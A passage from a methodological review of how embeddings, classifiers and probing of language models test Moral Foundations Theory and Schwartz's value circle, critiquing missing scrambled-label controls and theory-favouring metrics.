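Each rule covered half of the training tweets. When no suitable tweet was left, a non-moral one filled the gap.

The loss also falls as the reference moves away from every positive and negative in the other triples of its batch, whatever their labels. Training can therefore push two care tweets apart if they are in different triples of the same batch.

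Each tweet appears in at most one triple, so there were only 5,304 triples. The model went through them twice in batches of 32, or about 330 training steps. If the ten categories were ideally spaced, every pair would have a cosine of −0.11. The trained model's average cosines instead ranged from 0.05 between care and cheating to 0.51 between betrayal and subversion. Some of the original geometry evidently survived training, so the distances between labels are more informative than they would be in a model that had reached its lowest loss.

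### Three embeddings compared

Park and colleagues compared three versions of the embedding. The off-the-shelf version had learned to recognize similar sentences but had no training on moral labels. The self-supervised version trained on the tweets without their labels. It processed each tweet twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and learned to place the two results close together and far from those of other tweets. The label-supervised version trained on the triples.

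They then took the words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0, which lists words for each virtue and vice, and sorted their embeddings into clusters with an algorithm called K-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm groups nearby points. Two scores describe the result. The silhouette compares each word's average distance a to the other words in its cluster with its average distance b to those in the nearest other cluster:

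s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and the number of clusters with the highest average score counts as the best. Cluster purity is the share of words that have the most common label in their cluster, and is unrelated to the purity foundation.

| Embedding | Best number of clusters | Silhouette at that number | Cluster purity with ten clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 2 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
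| Self-supervised | 15 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Label-supervised | 9 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Nine clusters is close to the ten labels in the training data, but the clusters are not compact. A silhouette of 0.15 means that a word is typically only about 18% further from the nearest other cluster than from its own. Park and colleagues attribute the low values to the large number of dimensions. The 15 clusters found for the self-supervised embedding mean little, because 15 was the largest number they tried.

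Park and colleagues conclude that self-supervision is not enough and that a model needs human labels to represent several kinds of morality. A critic of the theory could argue from the same table that if the categories appear only after a researcher supplies them, they may not be natural groups in the text.

The failure of self-supervised training to produce moral clusters is weak evidence against the five foundations. Self-supervised training rewards a model for telling each tweet apart from the others, and a hashtag or a place name is usually more useful for that than a moral concern. It could easily fail to produce moral clusters even if the foundations were real. The self-supervised version also started from a different pre-trained model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

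The off-the-shelf embedding divides best into two clusters, which Park and colleagues connect to the earlier finding about what people should and shouldn't do. Yet when the algorithm has to form ten clusters, they match the dictionary with a purity of 0.56, without any training on foundation labels. Park and colleagues don't report the purity of a random grouping, so it is hard to judge how good that is. They also trained a simple classifier on each embedding and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the texts with a label and is usually right when it assigns one. Averaged over the labels, F1 was 0.39 for the off-the-shelf embedding and 0.57 for the label-supervised one. The off-the-shelf embedding therefore contains some information about the categories, but they are not the main way it divides moral vocabulary.

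### What the triples built in

Park and colleagues measured how close two labels are by averaging the cosines between all tweets with one label and all tweets with the other. The last column of the table gives the direction in which the triples move tweets that have only one label.

| Labels | Off the shelf | After label training | Effect of the triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity and purity | 0.255 | 0.793 | Together |
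| Betrayal and betrayal | 0.230 | 0.583 | Together |
| Care and harm | 0.146 | 0.276 | Apart, by the opposite rule |
| Care and cheating | 0.104 | 0.047 | Apart, by the outside rule |
| Care and fairness | 0.193 | 0.254 | Apart, by the outside rule |
| Care and purity | 0.205 | 0.495 | Apart, by the outside rule |
| Betrayal and subversion | 0.209 | 0.506 | Apart, by the outside rule |

Most cosines rose, even between labels that the rules push apart, so the ranking of the pairs matters more than the change in any one pair.

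Training on the triples directly rewards high similarity within each label, so that similarity is almost no evidence about the theory. The clear separation of virtues from vices in Park and colleagues' plots is also partly built into the training, because the opposite rule always pairs a virtue with a vice. This separation was already visible in the off-the-shelf embedding, perhaps because virtues and vices differ in emotional tone.

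After training, all five virtues were closer to their own vice than to any other vice, although the triples did not link these pairs and the opposite rule had pushed them apart. In the off-the-shelf embedding, this was already true of every virtue except purity. The result only weakly supports the way the theory pairs its labels, because fairness and unfairness are the same subject under any theory.

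Care also ended up close to purity, and betrayal close to subversion, although no rule required it. Park and colleagues looked for words shared by the tweets in each pair. "God" appeared often in both care and purity tweets, especially those about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion tweets shared "Obama" and "protest", which reflects the politics of the All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets. On this account, the similarities come from the topics in the corpus rather than from a relation between the foundations.

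The annotation probably contributed too. The coding guide says that a mention of prayer may be relevant to purity, and also to care if the prayer is for someone's well-being. People pray for one another after a hurricane, so annotators following the guide could put both labels on the same tweet. Tweets with both labels count towards both averages, and the triples pull them towards each other. The guide also lists "rebel" and "betray" as anchor words for both betrayal and subversion, with a note on whether the target is the group or authority.

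Shared topics cannot fully explain the second pair, because words in the dictionary are also close in the off-the-shelf embedding, and they aren't about Obama or a protest. The dictionary's betrayal words have an average cosine of 0.328 with its subversion words, slightly more than the care words have with one another (0.320). In this model, words for betraying a group and defying an authority have similar meanings. This resembles the survey evidence that loyalty and authority are hard to tell apart, but only for the vices. Among the virtues, the dictionary's loyalty words are about as close to its authority words (0.202) as to its care words (0.200).

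The individualizing and binding groups do not appear either. Among the training tweets, after label training, care is further from fairness than from any of the binding virtues, and harm is further from cheating than from any of the binding vices. This is only weak evidence against the theory's grouping as a description of these tweets, because many of the care labels come from hurricane tweets and many of the fairness labels come from protest tweets.

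### Checks against other data

Park and colleagues tested the embedding on the 10% of tweets they had held out and found much the same similarities, which rules out simple memorization. But the held-out tweets come from the same seven topics and share the annotators and the coding guide, so an embedding that had learned "god" as a sign of purity would still do well. The held-out tweets also had some influence on training, because Park and colleagues chose their training settings by how well a classifier predicted the labels, and they describe running that classification on the held-out tweets.

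The dictionary is a harder test, because the model has to apply what it learned from tweets to single words. The label-supervised embedding passes, with a cluster purity of 0.71. Park and colleagues call the dictionary "independently generated", although they also say that the theory's authors wrote it. Its five authors include Haidt and Graham, as well as Morteza Dehghani, who also co-created the Twitter corpus. Agreement between the tweets and the dictionary therefore shows that people working with the same theory use its labels consistently, but it cannot show whether the theory divides morality correctly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the dictionary in this role, as an "external semantic anchor" for features found inside models.

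### Transfer to new topics and corpora

A harder test is whether a model trained on one collection can find the foundations in another. Hoover and colleagues warned that this would be difficult, since even the moral relevance of the name Freddie Gray probably differs between Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets. Early results supported this warning. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023), BERT classifiers trained on other collections reached an F1 of only 0.20 to 0.35 on the Twitter corpus, while a simpler method that compares tweets with lists of moral words scored 0.38.

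*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between a corpus of tweets and a similar corpus of Reddit comments, leaving out purity. The table shows the results for a small version of BERT trained on Twitter. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the model finds.

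| Foundation | F1 on Twitter | F1 on Reddit | Precision on Reddit | Recall on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Authority | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

These F1 scores are low because the classifier called almost every Reddit comment non-moral. When it did label a comment as care, it was right 79% of the time, so part of what it learned still held on Reddit, but its threshold for assigning a label did not. Training on Reddit and testing on Twitter lowered F1 much less, from 0.56 to 0.42 for care. Some of the loss may come from the labels rather than the language, because the two corpora have different coding schemes. The Reddit annotators labelled equality and proportionality separately, and Naranbat and colleagues merged them into fairness.

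AUC is a better measure here because it does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a text with a label gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) trained an open eight-billion-parameter model on four collections and tested it on five others, including debate arguments, chatbot rules of thumb and Brazilian Instagram comments. It scored an AUC of 0.73 to 0.89 on those five. Mformer, an earlier set of classifiers, scored 0.62 to 0.86.

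More training on foundation labels does not always improve transfer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on samples of different sizes and tested it on new kinds of text. With 50 or 300 examples, it often did worse than the same model with only a prompt, especially on loyalty and sanctity. With 3,000 examples, it improved on care, fairness and authority but still did worse on loyalty and sanctity. Even when fine-tuning used 30,000 examples, the prompted model did best in 12 of 20 comparisons. Fine-tuned classifiers still did better on the collections they had trained on, which may explain why Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that prompted models missed much of the moral content that fine-tuned ones detected on Twitter and Reddit.

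The newer results support the claim that models can predict foundation labels from text, including text unlike their training data. They are not evidence for these foundations over other categories, because Chen and colleagues' prompting method also predicted Schwartz's ten values, the seven types of cooperation and ten common moral rules. It also identified liberty with an F1 of 0.97 on one set of short scenarios.

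Fu and Rizoiu's model predicted moral foundations partly from scores for the seven types of cooperation, which a dictionary-based tool had computed for each text. Without these scores, F1 for the foundations fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on short scenarios. The two taxonomies seem to pick out some of the same vocabulary, as one would expect when one includes deference and the other authority. This overlap doesn't show that either theory is correct. Shuffling the cooperation scores between texts and measuring how much of the benefit remains would test whether their content matters.

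### Right for the wrong reasons

A classifier may agree with annotators on every text without measuring the foundation. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) distinguishes reliability, meaning that a model assigns the same labels as people, from validity, meaning that it assigns them for the reasons the theory gives. Pita argues that a text expresses care only if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it. The text must also be distinguishable from one about fairness, loyalty or authority. A classifier that looks for words such as "harm" and "suffering" could be right most of the time without checking any of these conditions, but it would wrongly label a clinical report of an injury as care.

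People and models can rely on the same misleading cue. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it was a weak sign of attraction. The researchers could check the ratings against an independent fact, whether the daters exchanged contact details, but moral foundation labels can only be checked against the judgments of more annotators.

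A model's agreement with human labels can be unstable, as the authority foundation shows. When earlier researchers asked GPT-4 about one foundation at a time, it found about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. In another study, GPT-4 was shown all the foundations at once and applied the authority label far too often. Results for care were stable across the same changes of wording. Chen and colleagues report that asking about all foundations together raised F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43, which they attribute partly to the model using one label to predict another. If so, a model could reproduce the theory's pattern of related foundations in its answers by relying on how the labels go together, even where the text gives little sign of that pattern.

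A classifier could use the anchor words in the Twitter corpus as a shortcut. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) lists the test texts that its classifiers scored highest. Those for sanctity include a tweet about "sacred human dignity" and a comment calling incest "disgusting". Both "sacred" and "disgusting" are in Hoover and colleagues' coding guide. The labels are reasonable, but a classifier that detected only the anchor words could have assigned them too.

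Fu and Rizoiu tried to make the basis of their model's predictions easier to inspect by training it to find the words that annotators had marked as evidence. The words it picked out closely matched the annotators' and affected its predictions. The model is therefore less likely to be relying on an irrelevant cue such as a hashtag, unless the annotators relied on the same one. Pita proposes going further by breaking each foundation into separate yes-or-no questions, with a quotation from the text to support each answer and an explicit rule for combining the answers. Pita has not yet demonstrated the method on moral foundations and warns that it cannot validate a theory, since a valid instrument will still measure the wrong thing if the theory is mistaken.

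### Missing controls

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one corpus and one theory, and they suggest comparing moral foundations with Schwartz's values. They did not run a control with shuffled labels, though 330 steps of training on such labels would probably not have improved the dictionary clusters. They also used the same random seed throughout, so their results do not show how much the similarities vary between training runs.

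Retraining the embedding with one topic left out at a time would test their explanation of the unexpected similarities. If hurricane relief made care and purity similar, an embedding trained without the Hurricane Sandy tweets should place them further apart. Recomputing the averages without tweets that have both labels would show how much the double labels contributed, without any new training.

The most useful addition would be a control that tests a rival taxonomy, based on cooperation, against the off-the-shelf embedding, which was trained on neither set of labels. Park and colleagues have already scored that embedding against the moral foundations dictionary, at 0.56 with ten clusters. Judging whether this favours moral foundations theory requires the same score for a cooperation dictionary, adjusted for differences in the number of categories and the number of words in each. This would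 be easier and fairer than training a second embedding on cooperation labels, which would reveal little because each embedding would probably match its own theory's dictionary best.

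## Training with the true value order and with a scrambled one

Unlike Park and colleagues, Yeste and Rosso ran a scrambled control in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026). They built Schwartz's circle of values into a text classifier, then repeated the procedure with the values in a random order. In training, the random order did about as well as Schwartz's. When they used the circle to revise the classifier's finished predictions, only Schwartz's order clearly improved them, and they concluded that the true geometry matters. But they measured the improvement by distances on Schwartz's circle, which favored that order.

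### Nineteen values on a circle

The classifier takes single sentences from news articles and political manifestos and predicts which values each one expresses. It uses a later version of Schwartz's theory that has 19 values, splitting several of the original ten (power, for example, becomes dominance, or control over people, and resources) and adding face (one's public image) and humility. Annotators found no value in about half of the 74,231 sentences and more than one value in only about 6%.

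Yeste and Rosso number the values from 0 to 18 in their order round the circle. The distance between values i and j is

d(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|),

where the second part counts the steps between them by the shorter route. Achievement and power (dominance) are one step apart, a distance of 0.11. Achievement and benevolence (caring) are eight steps apart, a distance of 0.84. The largest possible distance is 0.95, because a circle of 19 values has no exact opposites.

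One control applies the same formula to a random order. The other replaces the circle with distances based on how often annotators gave two labels to the same sentence.

### The order as a training penalty

The baseline classifier learns a separate yes-or-no decision for each value. To bring in the circle, Yeste and Rosso added a penalty to its loss:

λ × average over sentences of [ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ d(i, j) pⱼ / Σᵢ yᵢ ],

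where yᵢ is 1 if the annotators marked value i and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to value j, and λ sets the strength. If the annotators marked only achievement, a probability of 0.3 for benevolence (caring) adds 0.25 to the sum. The same probability for power (dominance) adds only 0.03.

The table shows averages over five training runs. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the 19 values. Circular error is the quantity in square brackets, measured on Schwartz's circle for the test sentences.

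| Distances used in training | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Circular error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2934 | 0.1342 |
| Label co-occurrence | 0.2945 | 0.1269 |
| Random order | 0.2949 | 0.1273 |
| Schwartz's order | 0.2958 | 0.1305 |

Training with Schwartz's order gave a Macro-F1 0.0009 higher than training with the random one, a difference far smaller than the typical variation between runs, which is about 0.005. The random order gave a slightly lower circular error, although that error is calculated using Schwartz's distances.

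The likely reason is that all circular orders contain the same distances. Each value always has two others one step away, two more two steps away and so on, with an average distance of 0.53. The penalty therefore mainly teaches the model to lower its probabilities for values the annotators did not mark, which reduces circular error under any order.

Huynh, Nguyen and Kim (2026) tested this explanation directly in *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition*. They trained models to recognize facial expressions, with a penalty based on a well-known map of emotions by pleasantness and arousal. They also trained versions with the distances shuffled and with all distances equal. When all distances equal D, the penalty is D × (1 − the probability of the correct label), which contains no information about which emotions are close. This equal-distance penalty raised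 the recognition score as much as the true map did on one collection of faces, and more on another. Yeste and Rosso could run the same control by setting every distance between different values to 0.53.

They also changed the labels so that values near an annotated one counted as partly present. The target for a value at distance d was exp(−d²/τ), with τ between 0.1 and 1. Macro-F1 fell to 0.165. Even at the smallest τ, a value one step from an annotated one gets a target of 0.90, so the model learns to predict values that the annotators usually left out. A random order would have had the same problem, so the failure is not evidence for or against Schwartz's theory.

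### The order as a decoder

A decoder turns a classifier's probabilities into a final set of labels. The baseline applies a threshold to each value separately. Yeste and Rosso's decoder instead chooses the set with the highest total score:

Σᵢ uᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the values in the set and the second over all pairs of them. The margin uᵢ is the log-odds of value i's probability minus the log-odds of its threshold, so it is positive when the value passes. Wᵢⱼ is a reward of up to 0.1 for values within two steps of each other, a penalty of 0.2 for values at least eight steps apart, and zero otherwise. The full formula also has a penalty for large sets, but the tuning procedure switched it off.

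Suppose power (dominance) clearly passes its threshold and benevolence (dependability), on the far side of the circle, passes by 0.15. Adding benevolence would incur a penalty of 0.20 and change the score by 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the decoder drops it. If power (resources) misses its threshold by 0.05, the reward of 0.1 for being next to power (dominance) is enough to include it. The decoder can therefore change only predictions near the threshold, and it changed them for about 2.5% of the test sentences.

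Yeste and Rosso judged the results by a "geometry cost", which adds up three quantities:

- the share of wrongly added labels that are at least eight steps from every annotated value
- the share of wrongly added labels that are within two steps of an annotated value
- the correlation between the distance separating two values and how often the classifier confuses them, which is negative if it mostly confuses neighbours.

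They tuned the decoder on separate validation sentences. Among the settings that kept at least 99% of the baseline's Macro-F1, they chose the one with the lowest geometry cost.

| Decoder | Macro-F1 | Geometry cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 0.2934 | 0.5634 |
| Label co-occurrence | 0.2935 | 0.5628 |
| Random order | 0.2935 | 0.5625 |
| Schwartz's order | 0.2943 | 0.5480 |

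Schwartz's order had a significantly lower cost than either control in all five runs. Yeste and Rosso present this as their main evidence that the order itself produces the gain.

### What the geometry cost can show

The comparison shows that the Schwartz decoder makes predictions more consistent with Schwartz's theory without making them less accurate. But this doesn't mean the theory describes the sentences better than another order would, because the decoder removes labels that are far apart on Schwartz's circle, and those are the labels the cost counts. The random decoder acts on other pairs, so there was little reason to expect it to lower this cost. Significance tests rule out luck in the choice of sentences, but they don't remove the advantage built into the cost.

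Yeste and Rosso compare all three decoders against the same starting cost, 0.5634. Scoring each decoder on its own order would have required a separate starting cost for each, because moving the values around the circle changes which mistakes count as distant. Neither the main results nor the appendices include such scores.

Of the three parts of the cost, the correlation accounts for more than the whole improvement, moving from −0.137 to −0.154. The share of distant errors fell only from 0.509 to 0.507, and the share of near errors rose from 0.191 to 0.195. Since the decoder adds neighbours of labels it has already chosen, some of its wrong additions will make this correlation more negative. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from new mistakes in the places where the theory predicts them.

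The co-occurrence control may also be a poor stand-in for an alternative arrangement of values. Its distance between two labels is 1 minus the share of sentences that have both, out of those that have at least one. Sentences with two labels are so rare that almost every pair would be more than 0.75 apart, the cutoff for a penalty. If Yeste and Rosso kept that cutoff, this decoder discouraged nearly all combinations.

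### Scoring each order on its own circle

In an invented example with four values, Schwartz's order around the circle is benevolence, security, power, stimulation, so benevolence is opposite power and security is opposite stimulation. A scrambled order swaps security and power, which puts benevolence opposite security. If the decoder finds two opposite labels on a sentence, it drops the less probable one.

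Annotators label two sentences with benevolence alone. The classifier wrongly adds power to the first and security to the second, but in both cases it gives the added label a lower probability than benevolence.

| Decoder | Opposite errors on Schwartz's order | Opposite errors on the scrambled order | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Schwartz's order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled order | 1 | 0 | 1 |

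The decoders trained with Schwartz's order and with the scrambled order do equally well against the annotators' labels, as the second column of results shows. The first column alone would suggest that Schwartz's order works and the scrambled one does nothing.

A symmetrical test would score every decoder on the order it uses. For an order π, let

gain(π) = C_π(separate thresholds) − C_π(decoder using π),

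where C_π is the geometry cost computed on π's own circle. The gain for Schwartz's order is 0.5634 − 0.5480 = 0.0154. A researcher could compute the gain for 1,000 random orders, tuning each decoder on its own cost, and count how many reach 0.0154. If half of them do, the original result shows only that a decoder can lower the cost it is tuned to lower. If almost none do, the classifier's probabilities fit Schwartz's circle unusually well. The decoder works on probabilities the classifier has already produced, so the test would require no new training.

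*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) ran this kind of test on image classifiers. It trained them to avoid severe errors, with severity based on a hierarchy such as the biological classification of species. It then randomized the hierarchy and used the random version for both training and scoring. The errors were much more severe than with the real hierarchy, so a true structure can produce better results than a random one even when each classifier is scored on the hierarchy it was trained with. Part of this gap probably existed before training, because classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike, and biological classification often places those species close together. Comparing how much training reduced error severity under each hierarchy would remove that part.

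By contrast, *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (2026) used the true hierarchy to score a model trained on a shuffled one, as Yeste and Rosso did. The model trained on the true hierarchy did much better, but the paper claims only that matching "the evaluation taxonomy" matters.

The starting losses would also be informative. Before Yeste and Rosso applied any decoder, the correlation between distance and confusion was already −0.137 in a classifier trained without the circle. This is weak evidence that the classifier's mistakes follow Schwartz's order. But the correlation might come from subtypes of the same value, such as the two kinds of power, which are adjacent on the circle and have similar definitions. In the paper's examples of edits, every sentence that gains a label gains another subtype of a value already predicted. For instance, the decoder adds societal security to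 a sentence labelled with personal security.

A fairer random order would keep such subtypes together and shuffle the 12 blocks, which still leaves about 20 million possible orders. If Schwartz's order did better than most of them, that would be evidence for the arrangement of the broader values.

### Agreement with the annotators

Suppose the four-value example has a third sentence, which both the annotators and the classifier label with benevolence and security. The scrambled decoder would remove one of these correct labels, while the Schwartz decoder would keep both. The Schwartz decoder would now agree better with the annotators, and comparing the labels would show this without using distances on either circle.

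Such an advantage would show that the order helps predict which values people find together in political text. It would be weaker evidence about conflicts between motives, especially if the annotators knew the circle and avoided marking opposite values.

In the study, Schwartz's order beat the random one by 0.0008 on Macro-F1, and the difference was not significant in any of the five runs. The tuning rule prevented a large loss of accuracy on the validation sentences but allowed a gain. The result is still only weak evidence against the circle, because the decoder changed few sentences and Yeste and Rosso tuned it for low geometry cost instead of high accuracy. A better test would tune the decoder for accuracy with each order, then check what share of its label changes agree with the annotators' labels.

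Yeste and Rosso also described the circle to a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and told it to avoid combining opposing values unless a sentence clearly expressed both. The model's geometry cost fell from 0.5757 to 0.5633, but its Macro-F1 also fell slightly, from 0.2430 to 0.2396. Here too, instructions based on the theory made the answers fit the theory better but did not bring them closer to the annotators' labels.

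Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, used a control that avoids this problem. They gave models short texts about Schwartz's values, chosen either at random or for their relevance to the sentence, and scored both versions against the annotators' labels. For a trained classifier reading whole documents, Macro-F1 was 0.285 without the texts, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with relevant ones, so most of the gain came from adding any of the texts, relevant or not. For Gemma, a language model not specially trained for the task, random texts added 0.001 and relevant ones added a further 0.020.

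All the texts came from Schwartz's theory, so this experiment tests the effect of their relevance, not the theory itself. Texts describing a scrambled circle would have tested the order of the values.

### Value groups as strict filters

Two earlier studies used the theory more rigidly. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) first used a model to detect sentences that expressed any value, then predicted particular values only for those sentences. This filter did not improve on predicting the 19 values directly.

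Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, used the theory's broader groups, such as openness to change and conservation. The model could predict a value only if it had also predicted its group. This filter can remove false labels, but it can't recover values that the direct model missed. If the direct model finds 50% of the sentences that express tradition, and the filter passes 80% of those, the combined system finds only 40% of the total.

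The best filtered system scored below the best single unfiltered model in seven of the eight groups. For growth, which covers 11 of the 19 values, Macro-F1 was 0.271 with the filter and 0.286 without it. Many of the differences were small, and Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once. They conclude that the groups are more useful as a soft guide than as a strict rule, though they did not test a soft version in this study.

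These scores are based on the annotators' labels, so they do not favour the theory in the way the geometry cost does. But the losses are weak evidence about whether Schwartz grouped the values correctly, since a filter that misses true cases would lower the scores even if the groups were correct. Yeste and Rosso did not try random groups of the same sizes, so the finding that models can learn the groups is also hard to interpret. A model might learn a random collection of 11 values about as well.

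### Value theories in contrastive losses

Other researchers have written value theories into contrastive training. *MoralCLIP* (2025) trains a model on images and captions labelled with moral foundations. Its loss pushes the cosine between an image and a caption towards

2 × (foundations they share / foundations either has) − 1.

The target for a pair is 1 if their foundations are identical, 0 if one has care and the other has care and fairness, and −1 if they share none. Care and fairness are as far apart in the targets as care and authority, so the formula does not build in the split between individualizing and binding foundations. But the loss does reward clustering by label, as other contrastive losses do.

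*Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) goes further and sets the distances between emotions during training according to their positions on a circle. Finding a circle in the trained embeddings would therefore not show whether emotions are arranged in one.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) arranges Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, rights and duties into hierarchies. Its training loss pulls together texts that share a branch of a hierarchy and take the same side, for or against the value. One of its main measures is how often the cosines between texts rank pairs in the order the hierarchy predicts. Its embedding beat two others by more than 20% on this measure, but neither had trained on these hierarchies, so the comparison shows that the training worked. To learn whether the theories' structure helped, Kim and colleagues would need to train an embedding on a shuffled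 hierarchy and measure its gain on that same hierarchy.

They also report a result that is not scored against the hierarchy. They used the embedding to help build value profiles of demographic groups from 5% of the data in an opinion survey, then gave the profiles to language models to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points higher than with prompts that only named the group. But the profiles contained information from real survey answers, which the simpler prompts lacked, and that alone could explain the gain. Building the same profiles with an embedding trained on a shuffled hierarchy would show how much the theories contributed.

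## Finding foundation directions in models not trained on the labels

Researchers can also leave a model unchanged and use a theory's labels only to find directions inside it. Two studies from 2026 did this with the moral foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues) found directions in 14 models and tested them on Reddit posts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson) compared the angles between six probe directions in three smaller models. Neither study trained a model on the labels, so their results are not guaranteed the way clusters are after contrastive training. But the labels still determine which directions researchers find, and any set of labels that a model can tell apart will yield directions.

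### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenarios that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. Another category covers breaches of social norms, which are odd or rude rather than immoral. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write more vignettes, bringing each category to between 216 and 242.

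They ran every vignette through a model and recorded the internal activity h at the last token (a word or part of a word). At each layer, the direction for care is

v = (average h over care vignettes) − (average h over social-norm vignettes),

rescaled to length 1. The score of a new text is v · h, which is higher the further the text's activity extends along the direction.

The new texts were Reddit posts that annotators had labelled with moral foundations. Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label. They did not use the posts to build the directions, so care posts could easily have scored no higher on the care direction than posts without moral content.

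They measured the gap between the two groups' scores with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the scores in one group to reproduce the distribution of the other. They divided it by the spread of scores within the groups. If both groups have the same bell-shaped distribution, the result is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the five foundations in the seven base models, which had learned only to predict text. Assuming bell curves, these separations mean the following:

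| Separation | Chance that a foundation post outscores a baseline post | Overlap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16, the lowest | 55% | 94% |
| 0.39, the median for authority | 61% | 85% |
| 0.71, for sanctity in one model | 69% | 72% |

Authority had the highest median of the five foundations. The directions contain some information about the labels, but the scores hardly justify the paper's description of them as "highly separable linear axes". Fu and Rizoiu's trained model reached 73% to 89% on the measure in the middle column, but on different texts.

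The choice of layer also raises these figures. For each model and foundation, Yu and colleagues report the layer with the largest separation, among those where foundation posts scored higher than baseline posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, baseline posts scored higher in 33% of layers on average. Using the same posts to choose the layer and to calculate its final score favours layers that did well by luck. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and reporting its score on the other half would remove this bias.

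The base models already show the separation, so it does not depend on later training to follow instructions. That training did, however, raise the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and lower it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. The size of a separation therefore depends partly on how a company trained its model, and is weak evidence of how distinct a foundation is in people.

### Which foundations lie close together

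A direction that separates loyalty from social norms may not separate loyalty from authority. Yu and colleagues tested this in an appendix by comparing the foundations in pairs. Loyalty and authority were very close in all 14 models, with separations of 0.06 to 0.27. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the direction ranks a loyalty post and an authority post correctly 52% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

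Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 of the models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, while loyalty and authority were 0.07 apart. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. The foundations therefore formed roughly three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness with loyalty and authority. This does not match the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations.

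Yu and colleagues attribute the middle group to pretraining and later training that reward compliance, and they warn against treating the result as a direct test of the theory. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and authority are also close in the base models. The 14 models are not independent tests, because they come in pairs that share pretraining and all processed the same vignettes and posts.

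Loyalty and authority were also close in the British survey answers, as were Park and colleagues' betrayal and subversion labels. This relation recurs most consistently across these methods, and it counts against treating loyalty and authority as separate foundations.

### Steering along the directions

Yu and colleagues then steered the models while asking them the MFQ-2 questions, from the revised questionnaire. They added αv to the activity at the last token of the prompt, with α up to 20% of the typical length of the activity vector at that layer. They took the model's answer to each question as the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each rating.

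They tried seven strengths, from −20% to +20%, and fitted a straight line to the changes in the matching foundation's score. A layer passed if the line had a statistically significant upward slope and explained at least 90% of the variation. At least one layer passed in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

This pass rate is weaker evidence than it appears. A model's output changes smoothly with its internal activity, so a small enough push in any direction changes the answer roughly in proportion. For about half of random directions, the answer would rise with the push. Since there are around 30 or more layers to choose from, a random direction would often pass in at least one.

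The size of the effect is more informative, provided one compares it with the effect of random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B the slope was 0.41 before instruction training and 1.42 after, so the strongest push moved the score on a five-point scale by about 0.08 points in the base model and 0.28 in the instruction-tuned one.

A second check is to record all five foundation scores each time, which would show whether the care direction raises care more than it raises loyalty. Agreement raises the score on every MFQ-2 item, so a direction that makes a model choose higher ratings would appear to strengthen whichever foundation the researcher scored. Steering did not seriously damage the 11 models that Yu and colleagues checked, whose scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

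They also broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activity as a few active features from a very large set. Steering with the ten features closest to a direction usually had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself. GPT-5.1 described what activated each feature, and human experts checked its descriptions. One care feature in Llama responded to graphic accounts of extreme suffering, as expected. However, the authority features included one for organizational management systems and one for job titles containing "assistant". The authority direction may partly detect institutional vocabulary, whether or not a text makes a moral point about institutions.

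### Six probes with matched neutral sentences

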